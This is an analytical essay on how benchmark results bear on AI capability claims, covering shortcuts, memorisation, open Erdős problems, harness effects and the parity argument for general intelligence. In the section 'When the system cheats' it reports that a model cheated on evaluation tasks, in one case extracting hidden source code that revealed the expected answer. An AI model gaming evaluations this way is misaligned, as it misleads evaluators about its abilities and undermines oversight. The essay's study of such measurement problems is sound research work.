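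Mitchell's group looked for shortcuts in ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. The group gave the puzzles to o3 and two other reasoning models, with the colours written as numbers, and asked them to produce the new grid and state the rule. When a model's grid was right, its stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which mean nothing to a person looking at coloured squares.

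The stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, even when both were wrong. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, though a model might state one rule and use another. The results suggest that accuracy alone overstated how well these models grasped the intended concepts. But most of the correct grids came with the right rule, so the results don't show that the models lacked those concepts.

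### Training aimed at the test

Fodor applies Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks. The law is an adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He compares the problem to coaching for an IQ test, which raises a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of their performance on other tasks. In one study he cites, training models on practice questions for certain benchmarks doubled their performance, while training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

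Fresh questions in the same format won't reveal this kind of training. A narrowly trained system might pass them with probability 0.8, against 0.9 for a capable one, so a pass gives a Bayes factor of 1.1. Evaluators need a different test of the same ability, preferably one the developer didn't know about. A capable system may also do worse in the unfamiliar format, but if its chance of passing falls to 0.7 and the narrow system's falls to 0.1, the Bayes factor rises to 7.

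Preparing for a test can also produce the ability the test measures, as when a student learns law while revising for an exam. Fodor takes the speed at which models reach top scores on new benchmarks as a sign of over-fitting. Rapid improvement in the underlying abilities would also raise scores quickly, so the speed alone is not enough to distinguish it from over-fitting.

### Help from tools or people

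Help that a model receives affects what its success shows only if the claim being tested doesn't include that help. Using a calculator, for example, matters if the claim is that the model can solve equations alone, but not if the claim is that it can solve them with a calculator. Fodor describes a subtler kind of help in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning assignments in which models and people could submit provisional solutions and see their scores. People could make little use of this feedback in the eight hours allowed, whereas the models quickly tried many slightly different solutions and kept improving their scores.

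Evaluators can test whether help explains a success by removing the help and running the system again. Suppose that with an expert's hints, a capable system would solve a problem with probability 0.8 and an incapable one with probability 0.5. Success with hints then has a Bayes factor of 1.6 in favor of capability. Without hints, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.01, which would give a Bayes factor of 40. Both kinds of system are less likely to succeed without hints, but a success would be much stronger evidence of capability.

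### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematicians can rule out memorised answers unusually well by setting problems that are still open. This can fail if someone has already solved a problem without others noticing. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in the existing literature.

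Later claims had a better basis, but many still came from uncontrolled attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) repeats the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that developers announce successes but not failures. Suppose a weak system solves each problem with probability 0.001 and a strong one with probability 0.05. Success on one problem chosen in advance favours the strong system by 50 to 1. If the developer instead tries 1,000 problems and announces only that it solved at least one, the weak system had a 63% chance of producing that announcement and the strong one was almost certain to, so the Bayes factor drops to 1.6.

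Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to avoid these problems. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. They had mathematical software and an offline library of papers dated up to 2022, but no human guidance or internet access. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

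A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra resolved three more in extra attempts, some with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Resolving two of the 68 conjectures is a low score but strong evidence that a system can do research mathematics. Suppose a system with that capability would resolve any one of the conjectures with probability 0.03, and a system without it would do so with probability 0.00001. A single success then has a Bayes factor of 3,000 in favor of the capability. Passing the law exam was weak evidence because systems without the relevant capability could often do it, whereas hardly any could resolve one of these conjectures.

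The result supports the claim that Astra can sometimes solve, without human help, an open problem that specialists care about. It doesn't show that Astra usually can. At the benchmark's success rate, each solution would cost about $10,000. The result also doesn't show that the solutions contain important new ideas, because a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find good questions, which in much of mathematics is the harder part.

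The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026 with an 18-page proof, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

The protection against memorised proofs won't last. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. No model Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include those solutions. For later models, evaluators can leave out any problem solved before their training data ended.

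OpenAI published many of the 17 solutions that month as part of a much larger release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, or about 9%. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve. Only 127 of the solutions came with machine-checked proofs. *New Math from OpenAI* notes that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and none of the three had a Lean proof.

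A Lean proof rules out most errors in the argument if the formal statement matches the original problem, but it can't show whether a human helped. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results.

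### The lookup-table machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, examines the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block first strengthens the idea behind the test by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages, including those the judge never sends. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence. It produces its responses entirely by looking up stored answers.

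A conversation with limited time and typing speed can go only finitely many ways, so programmers write down every conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second message, it searches for conversations that match everything so far. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

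Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason. He argues on conceptual grounds that no behaviour, however good, entails intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He doesn't require the process to be human. He thinks Martians who behaved like us but had very different minds would still be intelligent, and that it would be chauvinism to deny it.

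Philosophers have disputed both the verdict and the reason for it. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it isn't intelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) thinks the machine might be intelligent. Suppose scientists build a computational model of a mind. Another program could work out in advance what the model would say in every possible conversation and store the replies in a table. McDermott sees the table as an optimised version of the model, so anyone who grants mental states to the model should grant them to the table too.

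A capability is what a system can do, so the machine has the capability to hold an hour's conversation, whichever view of intelligence is right. Its inner workings matter to a capability claim only as evidence of how it would do on untested tasks, such as a two-hour conversation.

The probability of such a machine is a separate question that conversation can't answer. The table and a thinking system would both give sensible replies to every message, so each reply has a Bayes factor of 1 between them. Their relative probability therefore depends entirely on the prior, and the size of the table matters to that prior.

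McDermott limits the judge to 500 characters per message. With 50 characters to choose from, there are about $10^{849}$ possible first messages of that length. The observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Even if the judge chose from just 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, there would still be $10^{90}$ possible conversations.

Nobody could build the full table, so the prior for it should be practically zero. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defend Turing on this ground. They argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks, and that an impossible machine doesn't refute this. McDermott agrees that Turing wasn't defining thought, but he doesn't see why it matters whether the table could exist.

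A system that does well in long, varied conversations must be working out at least some of its replies, because a table of them all would be too large to store. This size argument doesn't show how well the system's methods would carry over to other tasks, and it doesn't rule out a lookup table on a short, public test. A table for SWE-bench Verified needs only 500 entries. Like Chollet's video-game table, it would fail on anything new, so fresh questions are a useful control.

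### Construct validity and Potemkin understanding

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can lack it even if none of its problems have leaked. Fodor cites FrontierMath, an earlier set of unpublished problems whose creators said that solving them takes deep theoretical understanding. He says that may be true for people, but whether it is true for language models is an open question.

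Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why an exam might be valid for people and not for AI. People misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal a misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

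In their formal version, an interpretation $f$ labels every possible example or definition of a concept as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is a smallest set for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

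So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. But a language model's interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. If it agrees with $f^*$ on every keystone question but differs elsewhere, the model has *Potemkin understanding*.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand in human ways. This is slightly too strong, because an exam would also be valid for a model with inhuman misunderstandings if each of them led to at least one wrong answer. But examiners had no reason to write questions that would catch such misunderstandings.

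They then tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model was asked to write an example that met given conditions and to edit an example, and it failed each task 40% of the time. It also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o, for example, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

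A correct definition was therefore poor evidence that these models could use a concept. It is less clear whether people would do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues treat a good definition as proof that a person can apply the concept, but many people could define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write one with faulty metre. The failure rates are for models that developers have since replaced. The argument about validity applies to newer models too, but researchers would have to measure those models' failure rates separately.

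### Mitchell's checks

Mitchell complains that most studies of AI benchmarks report only accuracy. She lists four further checks, each of which bears on different rivals.

| Check | Question | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system give the same answer when asked again? | Luck |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed after changes that wouldn't affect people's answers? | Leaked questions, shortcuts |
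| Generalisation | Does it succeed on other tests of the same ability? | Narrow training |
| Mechanism | How does it reach its answers? | Shortcuts, stored answers |

Mitchell and Martha Lewis used the robustness check on letter puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on the original puzzles. Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse.

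Consistency is the weakest check of whether a capability exists, because a system may repeat a memorised answer every time, and a system that works out hard problems may succeed only sometimes. On Erdős's problems, Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in one of three. Both are real successes, but the first shows a more reliable ability. The six disproofs also used three distinct arguments, which a single stored answer would not easily explain.

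Human exam candidates face some of these checks but not others. Exam boards write new papers each year and keep them secret, and invigilators stop candidates from getting help, because people would otherwise use leaked answers and helpers too. Marks for working give a little evidence of how a candidate reached an answer. But nobody asks a law student the same question five times, or rewrites it with odd symbols to see whether the answer changes. Examiners rely instead on long experience of how people with good marks later perform, and on studies that apply such checks to groups of volunteers.

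Psychologists are stricter with infants because they can't assume infants think like adults. In 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down, and took this as a sign of social judgement. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only after it was helped. When they varied the bouncing, the babies' preference changed with it. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show might have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

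## What a failure shows

An infant's failure can also mislead researchers. Babies may drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. When researchers showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or seemed to float in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should take the same care with machines. He relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is the knowledge a system has, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim", while one who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

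A person or system can have the competence to do a task but lack the capability to do it under particular conditions. Most adults know how to multiply ten-digit numbers but would lose track if they tried it in their heads. With pencil and paper, they could do it. An AI system may likewise fail at a task it has the competence to do because of an extra demand, such as an unusual answer format, a memory limit, ambiguous instructions or a missing tool.

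A test-taker may still fail after the extra demand is removed. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers taught American Sign Language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. He learnt some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn the grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

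### Why we excuse some failures

Observers often have to interpret a failure before anyone has run a second test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone who lacks an ability fails the test, and that 10% of those who have it also fail because an extra demand gets in the way. A failure is then evidence that the test-taker lacks the ability, because it is 10 times as likely without the ability as with it.

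| Test-taker | Prior for the ability | Chance that an extra demand interferes | Bayes factor against the ability | Posterior for the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted colleague | 0.95 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.66 |
| AI system | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.04 |
| AI system facing more obstacles | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 |

The failure has the same weight for the colleague and the AI system in the second row. But the observer still thinks the colleague probably has the ability and that something got in the way, while the AI system's failure seems to show conclusively that it lacks the ability. The generality assumption can produce this difference because it lets the observer count everything else the colleague does well as evidence of the ability. An observer who doesn't make that assumption about the AI system has only its record on similar tasks as evidence.

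Both responses are reasonable given the numbers, but the 0.1 may be wrong for machines. We know from experience that tiredness, nerves or a misread question can make people fail at things they can do, but most of us know much less about what has this effect on an AI system. If extra demands make a capable system fail half the time, the same failure favours the lack of ability by only 2 to 1.

Excuses should also be testable. If the colleague rests and gets a clearer question, an able person in the same position would fail with probability 0.02. If the colleague still fails, the observer's probability that the colleague is able should drop from 0.66 to 0.04.

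### The argument from odd errors

AI systems sometimes make mistakes that seem too basic for anything intelligent. Critics use such mistakes in an argument with two premises:

1. The system fails a task that any child can do.
2. Anything with general intelligence would succeed at that task.
3. Therefore, the system lacks general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The claim about children needs checking, because people may do worse than we imagine. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warns of "anthropofabulation", his term for the bias of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. Firestone explains that we picture a skilled person in good conditions and compare that person with a machine in bad ones.

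Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the second premise. They discuss *adversarial images*, which have been altered so slightly that people see no difference, but which an image classifier now mislabels. Critics have taken these errors as proof that classifiers learn only superficial statistics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the classifiers weren't guessing when they gave labels that were wrong by human standards, but were responding consistently to image features that people can't see.

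People have blind spots too. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you measure them. A being that didn't experience the illusion might find this mistake ridiculous. Nobody concludes from it that people lack general intelligence, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unfair to draw that conclusion about a machine from similar failures, which they expect of a strange intelligence.

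This refutes the premise as stated, but a critic can weaken it to "anything with general intelligence would seldom fail such tasks". The weight of an odd error then depends on how the critic found it. Suppose a generally able system fails 0.5% of simple tasks and a system without general ability fails 30%. If the critic chose the task in advance, a failure is 60 times as likely from the system without general ability. If the critic tried 1,000 tasks and published only the worst result, the failure is almost worthless as evidence, just as a success would be if a developer had picked it from 1,000 attempts.

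Chilson and Schwitzgebel go slightly too far when they say that sceptics can't justifiably use a bizarre failure on one task as evidence against general intelligence. It can be evidence, and even strong evidence if the task was a fair sample and tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the system. But adversarial images are not a fair sample, since researchers search specifically for images that cause errors.

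### Slightly altered problems

Sceptics have a stronger case when a system solves a familiar problem and then fails a trivially altered version. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested this in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the character believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model gave the same answer.

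A pair of problems like this rules out many other explanations for a failure. An awkward format or a poor memory should hurt performance on both versions, so it can't easily explain why the model fails only one. If a system that understands beliefs passes each version with probability 0.9, it has a 0.09 chance of passing the original and failing the altered one. A system that has learnt only the usual pattern might pass the original with probability 0.9 and the altered version with probability 0.2. It would then have a 0.72 chance of the same result, so the result favours pattern-matching over understanding by 8 to 1.

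Fodor collects similar findings about other early models:

- GPT-4 scored zero on two of five variants of a false-belief task and nearly 100% on others that were only slightly different.
- ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems fell by 70% when the researchers added irrelevant information.
- ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers to various questions when researchers reworded them slightly.
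- The order of the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

He infers that people make errors of execution because their memory is limited or their attention lapses, whereas language models fail because they have learnt superficial rules and missed the structure of the problem.

The false-belief results support this best, because the changes were small and the scores went from one extreme to the other. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret because irrelevant information makes the problems more demanding, and people who expect every number in a question to matter may also be misled by it. Researchers would need to give people the same altered problems to find out how much of the drop is specific to the model.

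A model can also have an ability even if its method is unusual. In one of Fodor's examples, language models beat experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. Models trained on neuroscience articles with the characters in reverse order did slightly better still, though they can't have been reading the articles as a scientist would.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so newer ones need their own tests. But the failures are good evidence that models in 2023 could get high scores with shallow methods.

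### Matching the conditions

Researchers can test whether an extra demand explains a difference between people and machines by giving both the same limits. Firestone describes several such studies of vision. In one, Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of image classifiers, which made them harder to fool. To make these classifiers call a cat a dog, the researchers had to alter the picture so much that it acquired doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also called it a dog. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the eye, which can't pick up the tiny changes in ordinary adversarial images.

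Some classifiers confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as calling a pattern of bars and swirls a crossword puzzle. The classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes these answers less absurd than they look. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on the same list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, criticised the study's statistical analysis, though their own re-analysis still showed some agreement above chance. This is a modest result, and it doesn't show that people and classifiers see the patterns in the same way.

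A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and neural networks. Researchers selected small patches of photographs by testing people, whose accuracy at recognising the object drops suddenly when a patch shrinks to a critical size. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually on the same patches, which seemed to reveal a basic difference. When Funke and colleagues selected new patches by testing a network, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

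Two studies have applied this thinking to language models. Earlier work had suggested that models were worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside each other. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) notes that the people had received instructions and practice while the models had received neither. With a short prompt containing less guidance than the people got, large models did better than people. *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares more and less demanding tests of the same abilities. The more demanding tests lowered scores, especially for smaller models and those with less training data, so a demanding test can exaggerate the difference in ability between a small model and a large one.

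### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a group at Apple reported a failure that became widely known, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The group gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

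The group analysed 25 attempts by each model at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but its accuracy and that of the other models fell to near zero as the puzzles grew. They began to struggle at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached the size at which they failed, though they had room for more. Providing the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

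*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the test. Its most damaging point concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models as failing at an impossible task.

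Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short. One had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he acknowledged running too few trials for a strong statistical test.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also replied that the length limit couldn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen's own estimate that the limit should have allowed 12 or 13 disks supports them here.

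Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing. But when the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

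Correcting the test can't explain all of the River Crossing results. The puzzle with three pairs was solvable in both studies, and Gemini solved it easily while the models in the Apple study failed it. That looks more like a difference between models than a limit on all of them.

The sudden collapse can also occur without any change in the model's reliability per move. If a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it will solve the puzzle with five disks 73% of the time, with eight disks 8% of the time, and with ten disks almost never. A person writing out the 255 moves for eight disks without a board would probably make a mistake too.

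Much of the dispute is therefore about which ability the puzzle should measure. The failures are good evidence that these models couldn't carry out long procedures by hand without errors, even when each step was small, but weaker evidence that they didn't know the method. The short programs don't settle whether they knew it, because standard solutions to the Tower of Hanoi probably appear in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues pointed out. A model could reproduce one without working anything out.

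### One model, two scores

A more recent case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player has to work out by trying things. The fewer actions a player needs compared with people, the higher the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two different *harnesses*, the software that runs a model through a test.

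| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model keep only its written notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

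A low score on ARC-AGI-3 in July would have been a poor reason to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly learn new games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol seemed to be working out each game from scratch after every move. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had already complained about these memory limits when an earlier model did badly.

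The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and someone who had to rely entirely on written notes would probably do worse too. Most of the failures in the Standard harness therefore seem to come from the memory limit. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes deciding what to write down has a reason to count those failures.

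The Standard harness is also the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

A model that scores below 100% on the games hasn't necessarily done worse than a typical person. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. Although OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, the two statements are compatible, because a game can be solvable without every player solving it quickly.

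Astra's success is hard to explain as matching familiar patterns. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### When the system cheats

METR (2026) faced a different problem when it estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three different rules for scoring attempts in which Sol cheated.

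| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | – |

When Sol cheats on a task, the result doesn't show whether it could have completed the task honestly. Counting cheating as a failure makes sense for testing the claim that Sol completes tasks within the rules, but it may underestimate what Sol could do if it followed them. Counting cheating as a success gives Sol credit for a task it didn't do.

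Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated is neutral only if cheating is equally likely whether or not the model can do the task. If a model cheats on 60% of the tasks it can't do and 30% of those it can, each of these attempts is 2 to 1 evidence that it can't do the task, and ignoring them makes the model look more capable than it is. Leaving them out also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

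METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol wasn't far beyond the best existing models. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might change all three figures.

### When a failure should count heavily

Repeated failures add little evidence if they share a cause. Ten failures in the same confusing answer format may be no stronger evidence than one. But if an able system had an independent 10% chance of failing in each of three different formats, failing in all three would favour a lack of ability by 1,000 to 1.

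A study by Kim and colleagues, which Firestone describes, comes close to this standard. The researchers trained nine image-recognition neural networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them performed at or near chance. The networks easily learnt other judgements about similar pictures, such as whether two shapes were touching, so the pictures weren't the obstacle. The answer format wasn't the obstacle either, since people and networks chose between the same two labels. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples.

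Another test might still have revealed the ability, but few other ordinary explanations for the failure remained. The failure is therefore strong evidence that those networks cannot learn the relation efficiently. It is much weaker evidence about AI systems with other designs.

Even a single failure can be important, depending on how someone plans to use the system. Suppose a company will let a system pay invoices only if it makes mistakes on no more than one in 1,000, and the system makes a mistake in a trial of 20 invoices. A system with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 2% chance of making any mistakes in such a trial, while one with an error rate of one in 20 has a 64% chance. The mistake therefore supports the higher error rate over the lower one by 32 to 1, but it hardly affects the claim that the system can pay invoices.

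For this decision, an error caused by a confusing format counts as much as one caused by a lack of ability, as long as the real invoices have the same format. If the company can change the format, it should do so and run the trial again, because the old result may not hold for the new format.

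## Whether AI claims should meet the standard used for people

A company might test an AI system on 20 invoices before letting it pay any, yet let an experienced bookkeeper start without a trial. People often treat intelligence the same way, assuming that nearly every adult has it but asking for further proof from a machine that does as well or better on the same tasks. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argue that this is a double standard, and that if people have general intelligence, so do current language models (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

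### The parity argument

In outline, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We credit people with general intelligence because of how they behave, without examining what goes on in their heads.
2. Current language models show as much intelligence in their behaviour as the people we credit with it, or more.
3. Asking for more from a machine than from a person is bias.
4. Therefore, we should credit current language models with general intelligence.

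Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. They rely on clear cases rather than an exact threshold for "sufficient", counting people as generally intelligent but not pocket calculators. According to Johnson, who described the argument for the university, they don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of people.

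They sort the evidence into three levels.

| Level | Examples | Do leading models reach it, according to Chen and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | They don't claim so, and few people reach it |

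Most adults could never win an olympiad medal, and nobody doubts their general intelligence for that reason. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than we already have for models.

Alan Turing made a similar argument in 1950, in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He considered the objection that a machine can't think unless it has feelings, and replied that by this standard you could be sure another person thinks only by being that person. In practice we follow what he called the polite convention that everyone thinks. He also compared his test to an oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has only learnt the answers by heart.

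Turing's paper supports only part of the modern argument. In a comment on Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran notes that Turing asked whether machines can think and hardly used the word "intelligence" after the title. According to Johnson, judges in a 2025 study of Turing's test took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual people. The judges must therefore have relied on poor signs of humanity.

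### What we know about people besides their behaviour

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying to the argument in the comments on Daily Nous, says the first premise leaves out what we know about other people besides their answers. We know that they have a human brain and, usually, that they aren't reading the answers from a phone. We also know from our own case that such a brain can produce such answers by thinking. Maudlin concludes that treating the same answers as better evidence of intelligence when they come from a person is proper reasoning, not bias.

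He compares this to buying fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something is an apple, unless we know that many people have been making convincing fakes. Suppose 99% of real apples and 90% of fakes look right. If one item in 1,000 is a fake, something that looks like an apple is real with probability 0.999. If half are fakes, the probability is only 0.52. The proportion of fakes affects the prior, and their quality affects the likelihoods. Background beliefs enter the law exam calculation in the same two places.

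But a careful shopper would then cut the apple open. If 99% of real apples and 1% of fakes have proper flesh and pips, finding them raises the probability that the apple is real from 0.52 to 0.99. Maudlin's argument therefore justifies further tests of AI systems, but doesn't show that every possible test would be inadequate.

Maudlin wouldn't accept output alone as proof of intelligence, however good it was, because a large enough lookup table could produce it. He thinks intelligence means doing what we do in an appropriately similar way, whereas Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as having broad and deep abilities. His point about evidence still applies to abilities, though. If we know a system learnt from a huge amount of human writing, we have more reason to wonder whether it will do as well on tasks people rarely write about.

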